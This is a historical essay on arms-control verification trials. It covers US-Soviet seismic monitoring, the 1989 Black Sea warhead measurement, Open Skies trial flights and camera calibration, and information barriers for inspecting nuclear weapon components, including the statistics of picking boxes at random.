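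To study nearby explosions, the scientists had to set off their own, so in the first week of September 1987 they detonated three buried chemical charges of 10, 20 and 10 tons in eastern Kazakhstan. *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* (Given, Tarasov and colleagues, 1990) examines the signals at distances of 156 to 637 kilometers. The charges were about the right size to simulate a hidden nuclear test. When the United States exploded a device in a salt cavity in 1966, the cavity weakened the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 60, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's (2018) Russian-language history of the project. With the same reduction, a one-kiloton test in a cavity would look like an ordinary explosion of about 17 tons.

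Amramina and Pilipenko also describe how a seismograph pen started moving two minutes before a scheduled explosion. Many onlookers thought the charge had gone off early. Holly Eissler, an American seismologist, immediately recognized it as a distant earthquake, possibly in the western Pacific. The charge exploded on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later. Small local earthquakes and mine blasts are harder than distant earthquakes to distinguish from a weapon test.

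### Objections in Washington and Moscow

In September 1986, NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites for the matching stations around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then said they could see the proposed sites only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. Moscow had already declined an invitation to do this. The seismologists refused too, so Washington limited them to seven days in the country. They chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples in a room in California.

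State Department spokesman Charles Redman said that nuclear testing could be settled only "in a government-to-government context", according to the Associated Press report *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort* (1986). Cochran answered that the visitors knew nothing about CORRTEX, and that the administration "might as well have invited the Kirov Ballet". Redman was right that a private group could not commit the United States to anything. NRDC seems to have accepted this, since its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says it called itself an "honest broker" and offered to hand the project over to the government. But the visa condition did not make the talks any more official. The administration was using the seismologists' visit to promote CORRTEX, its preferred instrument.

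The Pentagon opposed the project too. By the fall of 1987, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*, Cochran said that officials had stopped calling a test ban unverifiable and now argued that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. No seismic experiment could answer that objection. The Soviet defense ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. Velikhov's political backing still got the stations built, but it was not enough to let the scientists onto the test site in 1986 or allow them to record a Soviet test there.

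### The Nevada explosions of April 1988

The US government eventually relented, and in April 1988 nine Soviet scientists set up camp in a canyon at Deep Springs, California, with two trailers and 18 cartons of equipment. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Testing Verification* reports a one-year delay. The Soviet team brought a digital recorder that its engineers had upgraded for the project after seeing that American equipment was more advanced.

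On April 29 and 30, American scientists set off three chemical explosions in Nevada, equivalent to 10 or 15 tons of TNT. One used a ton of explosive in each of ten holes in the Black Rock Desert. Soviet and American instruments at Deep Springs detected it, as did the American station at Troy Canyon, 420 kilometers from the blast, but the station at Nelson, 690 kilometers away, did not. Early results suggested that stations could measure the high-frequency waves out to about 400 kilometers in Nevada's fractured rock, compared with at least 640 in Kazakhstan, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. Cochran concluded that the Soviet Union would find a complete test ban harder to monitor than the United States would. A treaty allowing each side the same number of stations would therefore have given them unequal coverage.

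The scientists involved overstated the results when they said these showed that a complete ban could be verified, even against tests in caverns. They knew when and where each charge would explode, so they knew where on the recording to look. A network monitoring a ban would have to detect unannounced explosions and distinguish them from mining blasts, and a few planned explosions cannot show how often it would fail.

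Participants later told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists had already known most of the results. Amramina and Pilipenko think the project mattered mainly because it showed politicians what seismology could do. They also credit it with getting the official talks moving, but there were other causes, and Pilipenko worked at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project. NRDC similarly credited the project with influencing an August 1986 vote in which the House of Representatives backed a one-year halt to funding for all but the smallest American tests. Negotiators dropped the measure when they reconciled the House and Senate bills.

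### Looking for a warhead on a warship

On the flight back from Nevada in 1988, Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do next. Their governments had agreed the previous December to experiment with ways of verifying limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, but had done nothing about it. These missiles are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear ones. The US government said nobody could verify such a limit, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships. The Navy also had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, partly because the subject was sensitive in foreign ports.

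Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a nuclear warhead. One academician claimed kilometers, while a joint study by American and Soviet scientists had calculated tens of meters. To settle this they needed a real warhead, which only the Soviet government could provide. Gorbachev ordered his officials to provide one over the strong objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory. Cochran (2011) recounts this in *The Black Sea Experiment*, having heard it from a colleague whom Khariton had told.

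The experiment took place on July 5, 1989, on the cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy had removed every cruise missile but one. The Americans brought two germanium detectors, one of which broke on the journey. They had not asked how long they could measure, and learned the evening before that the limit was ten minutes. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce it. Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter collected about 24 minutes of data above the warhead by adding periods for "setup and calibration".

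The two countries' teams used seven instruments. The last one in the table counts neutrons, and the others detect gamma rays. The table draws on Cochran's account, on *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990), and on a Soviet paper also called *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990).

| Instrument | Position | Result |
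|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector | On the launch tube, 0.73 m from the missile's center | 393 counts a second, against 36 on the empty tube beside it; identified uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet germanium detector | On top of the launcher | Similar measurement, with less sharply resolved energies |
| Two portable sodium iodide detectors, one from each country | Portable | Nothing beyond what the American germanium detector found |
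| Large Soviet sodium iodide array | On a ship passing alongside | Detected the cruiser's slightly radioactive steel, but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Did not detect the warhead; its operators said it could do so from 12 m |
| Soviet neutron detectors | On helicopters about 30 m and 76 m away | 6.9 and 2.9 counts a second above background, against alarm thresholds of 2.5 and 2.7 |

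Cochran and Fetter and von Hippel (1990) name different Soviet institutes as the operator of the ship-borne array, but they agree that it failed.

The germanium detector was useful mainly because it measures the energy of each gamma ray. Every radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a reading can show which materials are present. A detector that only counts gamma rays has a much harder task. If it counts *C* rays a second at distance *r* from the warhead, and the natural background is *B*, the greatest distance at which it could raise an alarm is

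*r*<sub>max</sub> = *r* √[(*C* − *B*)/(*C*<sub>min</sub> − *B*)]

where *C*<sub>min</sub> is the count rate that triggers the alarm. Fetter and colleagues estimated a background of 22 counts a second at the launcher. With an alarm set 4 percent above this, the range would be about 15 meters. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 meters of the ship, so so low an alarm would often go off with no warhead nearby. With an alarm at twice the background, the range is only 3 meters.

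Looking for particular isotopes mostly avoids the problem, because ordinary materials contain almost no plutonium and very little uranium-235. After ten minutes of counting, the detector could have identified both from about 4 meters above the warhead. From the side, it would have had to be within 1.5 meters to identify the uranium.

The helicopters had the longest range, but the reading at 76 meters was only just above the alarm threshold. Neutron signals weaken with the square of the distance, so scaling from the closer reading gives about 1.1 counts a second at 76 meters, well under the threshold. The detection at that distance may have been luck, and another pass could easily have missed the warhead. The Soviet paper gives a design range of 100 to 150 meters, which this experiment did not demonstrate.

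The experiment also wasn't blind, because the scientists knew which launcher held the warhead. If the Soviet navy had secretly moved it between tubes, or sometimes left all of them empty, the scientists could have estimated rates of missed violations and false alarms. They agreed afterward that shielding could defeat their instruments, which only pick up radiation that a weapon gives off by itself. Detectors that fire neutrons or gamma rays at an object are more reliable, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), which discusses the experiment while asking how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

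### What the spectrum revealed

The Americans detected a gamma ray from thallium-208, which showed that the warhead contained traces of uranium-232. Uranium-232 forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made the warhead's uranium from used reactor fuel. The signal from uranium-238 was weak, which meant that the uranium was highly enriched. The detector also picked up low-energy rays from uranium-235 that a few millimeters of lead would have blocked, so there was almost no heavy metal outside the uranium.

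Fetter and colleagues then tried to work out the weapon's design from the data. They could rule out a simple arrangement with a uranium shell directly around a plutonium one, but many other combinations fitted, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and 3 to 10 centimeters of explosive. They concluded that measuring for less than an hour from a few positions would not reveal sensitive design information. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, wrote that several readings a few centimeters apart might have shown whether the weapon had two stages, as a hydrogen bomb does.

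Cochran later heard that scientists at Livermore had learned more from the same data by comparing the spectrum with a library of American warhead designs, and had concluded that the weapon did have two stages. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that how much a measurement reveals depends partly on what the analyst already knows. Cochran thought the finding harmless to Soviet security. Russian weapons laboratories disputed the Americans' claim that the measurements revealed no secrets.

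The American team published the spectrum in *Science*, and according to Cochran it was still the only unclassified spectrum of a nuclear warhead in 2011. Once it was published, researchers anywhere could use it to design inspections, but weapons designers could also study it, and Cochran thought Chinese scientists might have done so. Cochran and Fetter proposed limiting this risk with a detector that recorded only a few agreed energies, an early version of the information barrier.

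Belyaev and his Soviet colleagues wrote that the helicopter system had detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. They named the frigate Truett and the aircraft carrier America among the ships inspected. The claim comes only from the system's developers, but if it is true, the U.S. Navy's refusal to confirm or deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons had not kept that information from the Soviet Union.

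Neither government adopted the instruments for an agreement on naval weapons. In September 1989 they set the cruise missile issue aside so that their strategic arms talks could continue. Cochran urged General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to have both navies store their tactical warheads on shore. Powell refused that December. He wrote, among other reasons, that moving the weapons back aboard during a crisis could alarm the other side and that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev pledged to take the weapons off their surface ships without joint verification.

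### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower arrangement in Geneva gave scientists a better way to get their work into a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, formed in 1976 under the disarmament conference there, worked on ways for countries to share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. Its members were government delegates, but they designed and tested a system without having to negotiate a ban. The conference did not begin full negotiations on the test ban treaty until 1994.

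The group ran three technical tests, known as GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged short lists of readings, such as a seismic wave's arrival time and strength. That kept messages small, but an analyst who doubted a reading could not check it against the original recording. For the second test, the group added the recordings. Having them would have helped in 1959, when American and Soviet seismologists could not agree on which readings to trust.

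The full-scale phase of GSETT-2 ran from April 22 to June 9, 1991. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. Each country's national center sent data to experimental international centers, which processed it and returned the results to everyone. The international centers had to coordinate their work and agree on a common list of events, which made the system more complicated. The group replaced them with a single center for the third test.

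GSETT-3 began full operation in 1995 and was meant to resemble routine monitoring, with data collected and analyzed quickly around the world, according to *GSETT 3*. The experiment exposed weaknesses in the stations. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismological institute that took part, reported that the most valuable stations were arrays at quiet sites. An array is a group of seismometers spread over an area, and analysts can combine their signals to make a weak wave easier to detect. NORSAR recommended replacing single instruments with arrays, and found that stations were useful only if they delivered digital data reliably. Countries also compared the GSETT-3 network's results with those from their own denser networks, which showed where the GSETT-3 network needed calibration. The experiment prompted some countries to install better stations.

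Much of this design went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. A single international center processes the data and distributes the results. The center does the monitoring, but governments are responsible for verification and decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

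The group had an easier task than the scientists on the Slava, because seismic stations can work far from any weapon. A country could join without showing foreigners a warhead or letting them onto a test site. Governments also chose the delegates and ran the stations, so they had fewer reasons to dismiss the results as the work of outsiders. But the process took 20 years. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, and adds that the group worked within existing arms control institutions. VERTIC, a verification research organization, has used it as the model for a proposed group on nuclear disarmament, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2019).

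The group's three tests covered only seismic monitoring. The treaty also calls for detectors at 40 sites for radioactive noble gases, which can leak from an underground explosion and show that it was nuclear. The CTBTO (2025), which is building the network, reports that by June 30, 2025, countries had installed 32 of these systems and 26 had met its technical requirements.

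## How did trial flights prepare the Open Skies Treaty?

The Treaty on Open Skies, which 25 states signed in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over any part of one another's territory. The aircraft photograph military bases from directly overhead, whereas seismic stations can monitor a country from far outside its borders. Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for Germany. The inspecting side must give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, submit its planned route at least a day before the flight, and finish within 96 hours of arriving. Any member can buy copies of the photographs. In *Open Skies*, Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) trace how negotiators arrived at these rules and how crews rehearsed them.

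President Eisenhower first proposed observation flights in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. President Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's commitment to openness. Canada persuaded Bush to include the members of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact and offered to host the first conference in Ottawa in February 1990. Canada and Hungary, which belonged to opposite alliances, decided to try a flight before the conference opened.

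### A flight without cameras

A Canadian military delegation landed in Budapest on January 4, 1990 to prepare for a trial flight (European Stars and Stripes, 1990). Two days later, a Canadian C-130 transport took off from the city's airport and flew a misshapen figure eight for three hours, between 1,500 and 4,900 meters, on a route that included Hungarian and Soviet military sites. The plane had no cameras or special radar, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off*, so the observers looked out of the windows.

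The flight showed that two countries from opposing alliances could arrange an inspection flight quickly and safely. It did not help settle the questions that divided the delegates in Ottawa and in Budapest that spring. The Soviet Union wanted to close large areas for national security reasons, have all members share the pictures, and use less revealing cameras. Clear and Block (1999), in *The Treaty on Open Skies*, report that the Soviet Union and its allies would accept photographs showing details down to 30 centimeters, while NATO insisted on 15.

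Delegates had hoped to sign the treaty in May 1990, but the talks stalled for more than a year. Dunay and colleagues credit the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 with ending the deadlock. That November the Soviet delegation agreed to open the whole country if flights over it used Soviet aircraft and sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. The trial flight over Hungary, which carried no cameras, is very unlikely to have produced that concession.

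### Cameras and radar over Canada

By Christmas 1991 negotiators had drafted about a third of the treaty, but they had not settled which sensors to allow, how sharp the images could be, or how to share them. Canada had promised Hungary a return flight once the talks made progress, and this time the two countries tested equipment. Winkler, Krasznai and Banner, who were involved, described the results in *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities*.

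Hungary sent its notice through an existing European diplomatic network and submitted a route for Canada to approve. Fourteen observers from both countries flew the route in a transport plane on January 15, 1992, to identify sites along it by eye. They passed over an air base, an army base, two nuclear power plants and a car factory, and the crew practiced getting clearance for restricted airspace.

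The next day a Canadian Convair 580 research aircraft flew the same route with a mapping camera, a radar, a low-light television camera and an ordinary video camera. Five Canadians operated the aircraft. One Hungarian observer watched the navigation from the cockpit, and two Hungarians and a Canadian watched the sensors. The Canadian agency that ran the aircraft adjusted the agreed routes and heights to suit its equipment, so the Hungarians depended on their host's aircraft and technical judgment.

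The photographs showed details as small as about 15 centimeters, as the planners had predicted. Analysts could make out car windshields and railroad ties, and could identify the types of airplane parked at an airfield. The radar had a resolution of about 6 meters, and the same airplanes appeared as dots of perhaps one pixel each. Radar works at night and through cloud, but at that resolution it rarely added anything to the photographs.

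The crews also learned that flight timetables had to allow for the long time it took to copy and share the images. Winkler and colleagues noted that countries with modern navigation equipment had an advantage, and suggested a common center that would fly missions for anyone who paid.

Canada and Hungary presented their results to the negotiators in Vienna, who were settling the last disputes over sensors. It is hard to trace any clause of the treaty to the flight. The final text limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimeters, the figure the Soviet side had wanted since 1990. It allowed radar images with a resolution of up to 3 meters, sharper than those from the trial, but Dunay and colleagues consider that too coarse to recognize vehicles reliably.

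### How flying height limits a photograph

A host country needs to know that a visiting aircraft's camera can't record more detail than the treaty permits. Sharpness depends on the film, the filter and the height of the aircraft as well as the camera, so approving particular camera models would not have been enough. The treaty's members decided to test each combination of camera, film and filter and calculate the lowest height at which a crew could use it.

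For the test, the aircraft photographs a calibration target on the ground, which has 19 pairs of black bars on a white background. The widest bars measure 50 centimeters and the narrowest 6.25. Analysts look for the narrowest pair that they can still see as two separate bars. The minimum height is then

*H*<sub>min</sub> = *H* × (30/*L*) × (0.4/*K*)<sup>0.45</sup>

where *H* is the height of the test flight in meters and *L* is the width of those bars in centimeters. *K* measures the contrast in the picture between a large white panel and a large black one, and 0.4 is the standard contrast at which the members defined resolution. The analysts average the result over at least five pictures.

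Suppose a camera like the one over Canada can just separate bars 15 centimeters wide from 1,500 meters, at the standard contrast. The smallest visible detail grows in proportion to height, so it would be 30 centimeters from 3,000 meters and 90 centimeters from 9,000. The treaty allows nothing finer than 30 centimeters, so the crew may not use this camera below 3,000 meters. If the contrast had been 0.5, the bars would have been easier to see. The formula corrects for this by treating the camera as slightly less sharp, which lowers the minimum height to about 2,700 meters.

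The choice of film can matter even more. Hungary later won approval for a camera with nearly the same lens as the one used over Canada. Its minimum height was 2,993 meters with one film and 1,972 meters with another.

Under this rule, an aircraft with a better camera has to fly higher, where clouds are more likely to block the view. Crews on early trial flights found it hard to get under low cloud without breaking the 30-centimeter limit. Some countries solved the problem by deliberately degrading their images. Ten members, including Canada and France, shared a container of sensors that fits under the wing of a C-130. Its panoramic camera had a minimum height of 5,290 meters, but a filter that degraded the image lowered this to 766 meters.

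The members also had to decide what "30 centimeters" meant. In June 1992 their joint commission in Vienna defined it as the width of one bar on the target. Photographic specialists normally count a bar together with the gap beside it, and by that measure the limit is 60 centimeters. Many participants were disappointed when they realized how much detail they would lose, although some negotiators apparently had the coarser limit in mind all along.

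Ten inspectors from different countries judged each result by eye, using a magnifier on the original negative. The organizers dropped the highest and lowest readings and averaged the other eight. Computer analysis could have been far more precise. In one test on a video image taken from 900 meters, software measured the width of a pixel on the ground as 17.3 centimeters, to within a millimeter. But Dunay and colleagues recommend such software only as a supplement, because inspection by eye may owe its credibility to its simplicity. A delegate could count bars through the magnifier without trusting another country's program.

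### Checking the aircraft and the film

Soviet officers worried that a foreign aircraft might carry hidden sensors. The treaty therefore gives the host a "taxi option", the right to supply the aircraft. Because a host could supply poor cameras, the United States and others insisted that, after an introductory period, a taxi aircraft carry all the permitted sensors, working at the full treaty resolution.

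If the visitors bring their own plane, the host can inspect it for up to eight hours and ask for a demonstration flight over a calibration target. The sensors have covers that crews can remove only from outside, which stops anyone from taking pictures on the way to the host country. The host's escorts fly on the mission, including one for each sensor control station. The crew may not transmit images from the air.

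The treaty's members used film partly because both sides could physically track it. On a joint trial flight over Scotland in 1996, a British operator changed the film while an American official watched and then initialed a record of the change. After a flight, the two sides can develop the film together in the host country. If the visitors prefer to develop it at home, the host may send two people with them to watch the processing and bring back a copy, as Clear and Block explain.

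The treaty calls the approval of an aircraft with its sensors "certification". At a full rehearsal near Cologne in June 1997, the German organizers had to limit attendance to 40 observers, the treaty's maximum. The observers divided their time among the aircraft, the ground target and the photographic laboratory, where staff developed film overnight in front of them. The organizers tested 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and height, and all of them passed.

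A larger rehearsal in Bavaria in August 2001 revealed a problem that one country might not have noticed on its own. German and French calibration targets gave minimum flight heights that differed by 20 percent because their bars were spaced differently. Inspectors accepted results between 25 and 35 centimeters, about 17 percent either way, so a camera could have passed the test with one target and failed it with the other. The problem was much easier to discuss before an official approval depended on it.

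### Ten years of trial flights

The treaty could not enter into force until 20 states had ratified it, including every state with a quota of eight or more flights. By mid-1995, 22 states had ratified it, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had not. Some Russian officers feared espionage, and President Yeltsin was at odds with the parliament. The United States cared more about getting Russia to ratify a treaty on strategic weapons. Ukraine ratified in 2000, Russia and Belarus did so in 2001, and the treaty took effect on January 1, 2002.

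In the meantime, the members applied the treaty provisionally, following parts of it before it legally bound them. Their commission first met nine days after the signing and had adopted 24 decisions on technical and procedural matters by 2000. The trial flights were voluntary, and countries arranged them in pairs or small groups. Participants followed most of the treaty's rules, but they shared images only among themselves and sometimes kept areas of airspace closed.

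Dunay and colleagues count some 350 trial missions by the end of 2001, and another 42 involving countries outside the treaty. Every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan took part. The annual number of missions rose from 4 in 1992 to 64 in 1999, when it reached 39 percent of the flights the initial quotas would have permitted. The table shows the most active countries. Its figures are counted from Dunay and colleagues' list of flights between signatories and rounded to the nearest five.

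| Country | Flights as inspecting side | Flights as host |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60 | 45 |
| United States | 40 | 25 |
| Russia | 35 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 30 |
| Hungary | 25 | 25 |
| Ukraine | 20 | 30 |

Some of the early flights were experiments. In the fall of 1992, aircraft from Canada, Denmark and Russia flew three very different radars over the same targets in Hungary, and the commission used the results to write rules for testing radar. Later flights were mostly repetition, but crews found problems that a single well-prepared demonstration would probably have missed. A flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic for about an hour and a half. The shared sensor container caused delays because crews had to remove it after every mission and return it to Brussels. They also could not repair its camera in flight.

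Repeated trial flights also made the procedure routine. Aviation Week's *Open Skies Over Benelux And Germany* describes Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg officials checking a Russian flight plan and arranging it with air traffic control in three countries. During the trial years Russia let visitors fly over its missile silos, and in June 1999, while American forces were assembling for Kosovo, it made a trial flight over US bases in Germany.

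The list has no flights by or over Russia in 1996 and 13 in 1997, including one over Canada that the Government of Canada dates to August 6. The experience may have made Russian officials more comfortable with the treaty, or they may have flown more because they had already decided to cooperate. One practical reason to ratify, according to a 2001 briefing for the Russian parliament, was that the flights would add 6 to 7 percent to the information Russia collected.

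The trials were also expensive. In September 1997, three months after its successful rehearsal, Germany's Open Skies aircraft collided with an American military transport over the South Atlantic, killing everyone on both planes. Germany did not replace the aircraft and used other countries' planes for its flights.

Dunay and colleagues call the trial period a success. They are not impartial, since one of them, Márton Krasznai, was a Hungarian diplomat who had also helped write up the flight over Canada. But later events support their view. Between April and July 2002, all the aircraft that members had scheduled for official approval passed, and regular flights began in August.

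The trials gave much less information about whether a host could hide something. An inspecting side has to reveal its route at least a day before it flies. The Congressional Research Service expected that to be too little time to conceal large military formations, while Dunay and colleagues think it is enough to hide movable equipment. Both could be right. Counting bars on a calibration target, as the trials did, could not show how often an inspecting side would miss a hidden missile launcher.

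### Disputes and withdrawals

For years the flights continued even when relations were bad. In April 2014, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, Hungary and Canada flew together over southern and southwestern Russia on a route Russia approved. According to honvedelem.hu's *Hungarian–Canadian Observation Flight in Russia* (2014), the two countries chose the area because of the situation in Ukraine.

Digital cameras later caused a dispute. During the negotiations Moscow had objected to electronic sensors in general, because its technology lagged behind the West's, and the treaty mentioned only video cameras. Members could add other sensors by consensus, and they eventually allowed digital cameras. By then Russia was putting them on its aircraft while the Americans still used film. Some American officials feared that Russia would learn too much from the new images. In September 2018 the United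 States at first refused to approve a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, a Tupolev Tu-214, but approved it later that month.

Other disputes were about territory. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its region between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. It also barred flights within 10 kilometers of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty prohibits flights within that distance of a non-member's border, and Russia recognized both regions as independent states. Georgia and most other members considered them part of Georgia, a treaty member. Georgia refused Russian flights in response, and the dispute kept the members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

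In September 2019 Russia refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over part of a large military exercise. The United States had restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in retaliation for Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad.

The trial period had shown that the cameras met the agreed limits and that former enemies could run the flights together. But it could not settle whether Abkhazia was a country or keep governments willing to accept inspection after relations worsened. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, citing Russian violations, and its withdrawal took effect that November. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. It said it had not received adequate guarantees, and left in December 2021. The treaty stayed in force among the others,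 but almost all of them had wanted their flights mainly to look at Russia and Ukraine.

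## How can both sides trust an instrument that looks at secrets?

An Open Skies crew could protect its host's secrets by flying higher, which made the photographs less detailed but still clear enough to show an airfield. A compromise is harder to find for nuclear warheads, because the gamma rays that identify a warhead's materials also give clues to how the host made them and what surrounds them. American scientists found this when they held a detector over a missile on the cruiser Slava. Showing inspectors the full measurement may reveal how the weapon is built, but if they see none of it, they have to take the host's word.

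In Field Test 34, part of a program that ran from 1963 to 1967, American researchers examined whether inspectors could tell that nuclear material had come from a dismantled weapon. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), they concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about the weapon's design to be confident. They also considered tampering with the equipment a real risk.

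### A box with a red and a green light

An information barrier is meant to avoid this choice. It compares data from a detector with criteria that both sides have agreed on, and shows only whether the object passed. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe one that their scientists built together. A germanium detector measures the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and software checks whether they match the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the data.

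Inspectors who see only a colored light have to trust the box that produces it. The host could rig the box to show green for any container, or add a hidden trigger so that it worked correctly in every test and gave a false result only when a host employee wanted it to. Authentication assures the inspectors that the host has done neither. The host, in turn, worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the full measurement, and needs assurance that it doesn't, which is called certification.

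Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. Whichever side supplies the instrument, inspectors or host, knows what is inside it, but the other side doesn't. After a measurement, the inspectors would like to take the instrument apart to check it, while the host would like to keep it because traces of the secret data might remain in its memory. An AI inspector, meaning an AI system that examines confidential material and reports only an agreed minimum, would raise the same two fears.

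Countries without nuclear weapons have their own reason to want a barrier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars them from acquiring nuclear weapons, so their inspectors should avoid learning how to build one.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The first big international effort to build such a system, the Trilateral Initiative, began on September 17, 1996. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, launched it with the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Hans Blix, according to the Acronym Institute's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). Mikhailov had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988.

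The Trilateral Initiative aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium and uranium from American and Russian weapons, so that neither country could use the material in weapons again. The agency's normal inspections were designed for civilian material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that a country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure it. Measuring a weapon component that way would give away secrets. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) describes the option of waiting until the two countries had processed the material into a form that revealed nothing. But nobody outside would have checked it in the meantime. The initiative therefore looked for a way to inspect the material while it was still in classified form, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

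Experts from the three parties designed AVNG, an instrument for measuring plutonium that has two kinds of detector behind an information barrier. A gamma-ray detector measures the proportions of the plutonium isotopes. A neutron detector picks up spontaneous fissions, mostly of plutonium-240. Each fission releases several neutrons almost at once, so the instrument can estimate the mass of plutonium-240 by counting how often neutrons arrive together.

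Suppose the neutrons indicate 180 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium. The total is then 180/0.06, or 3,000 grams. (A real instrument also has to correct for other isotopes and for neutrons that trigger further fissions.) The barrier would compare that total with an agreed minimum and show only that the object had passed.

The inspectors could not test the instrument on a weapon component of known composition, because the composition was secret. They would have had to calibrate and authenticate it with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the real components. An instrument could therefore pass every test and still give a wrong result on a real component.

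By 2002 the three parties had drafted a model agreement and worked out approaches for particular sites. But newly elected leaders in both countries declared the project a success and dropped it, according to Shea. He had run the IAEA's office for the initiative and had reason to regret its end, but he is surely right that the governments stopped before their experts had finished. The United States kept paying for AVNG, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it, according to Smith in *AVNG*. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

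### Joint design and a make-believe bomb

In a more modest effort that began in 2007, scientists from four Norwegian laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each country built a copy. Because the output was so simple, both sides needed to know exactly how the device produced it.

The designers built the box from ordinary commercial electronics, in modules that could be separated and inspected for unauthorized changes. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the removed one away and examine it. After the measurement, they could check every module except the one that had processed the data. This gave each side most of what it wanted, but a hidden program would do the most harm in the module the inspectors could not check.

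In June 2009 the two countries tried out the boxes in a mock inspection in Norway. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that had come to watch one being dismantled. They swapped their real roles partly to avoid spreading weapon secrets and partly to see the problem from the other side. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium core. VERTIC, the verification research group, observed the exercise.

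The box showed green all four times the inspectors used it. This was a fairly easy test, because cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays at well-known energies, while plutonium gives off many weaker ones. The exercise also didn't test authentication or certification, since both teams assumed that they had approved the equipment beforehand. It showed that a barrier could fit into the routine of an inspection, but not that suspicious governments would trust one.

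Later versions came closer to the real task. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes one that checks for plutonium-239 and measures its ratio to plutonium-240, which is higher in weapons plutonium than in plutonium from ordinary power reactors. In 2016 the project put the complete design, the software and its own performance data online so anyone could look for flaws. Its scientists said the box was a research tool and not ready for use.

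### Choosing boxes at random

Inspectors can't open the box they have just used on a warhead, but they can open others like it. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes that look identical, and the inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and four more to take apart. If the host has altered one box, the inspectors have a 4 in 10 chance of opening it, a 1 in 10 chance of using it on the warhead, and a 5 in 10 chance of leaving it unused.

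In general, if the inspectors take apart *k* boxes out of *n*, they expose a single altered box with probability *k*/*n*. If the host has altered *m* boxes, the chance of opening at least one becomes

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The table gives the results for ten boxes, with one used and four taken apart.

| Altered boxes | Chance that inspectors open one | Chance that they use one and open none |
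|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |

The host has at best about an 11 percent chance of fooling the inspectors, and that attempt carries a 67 percent risk of exposure. Exposure becomes much more likely over several warheads. If the host alters one box in each of ten fresh batches, it has only about a 0.6 percent chance of never being exposed.

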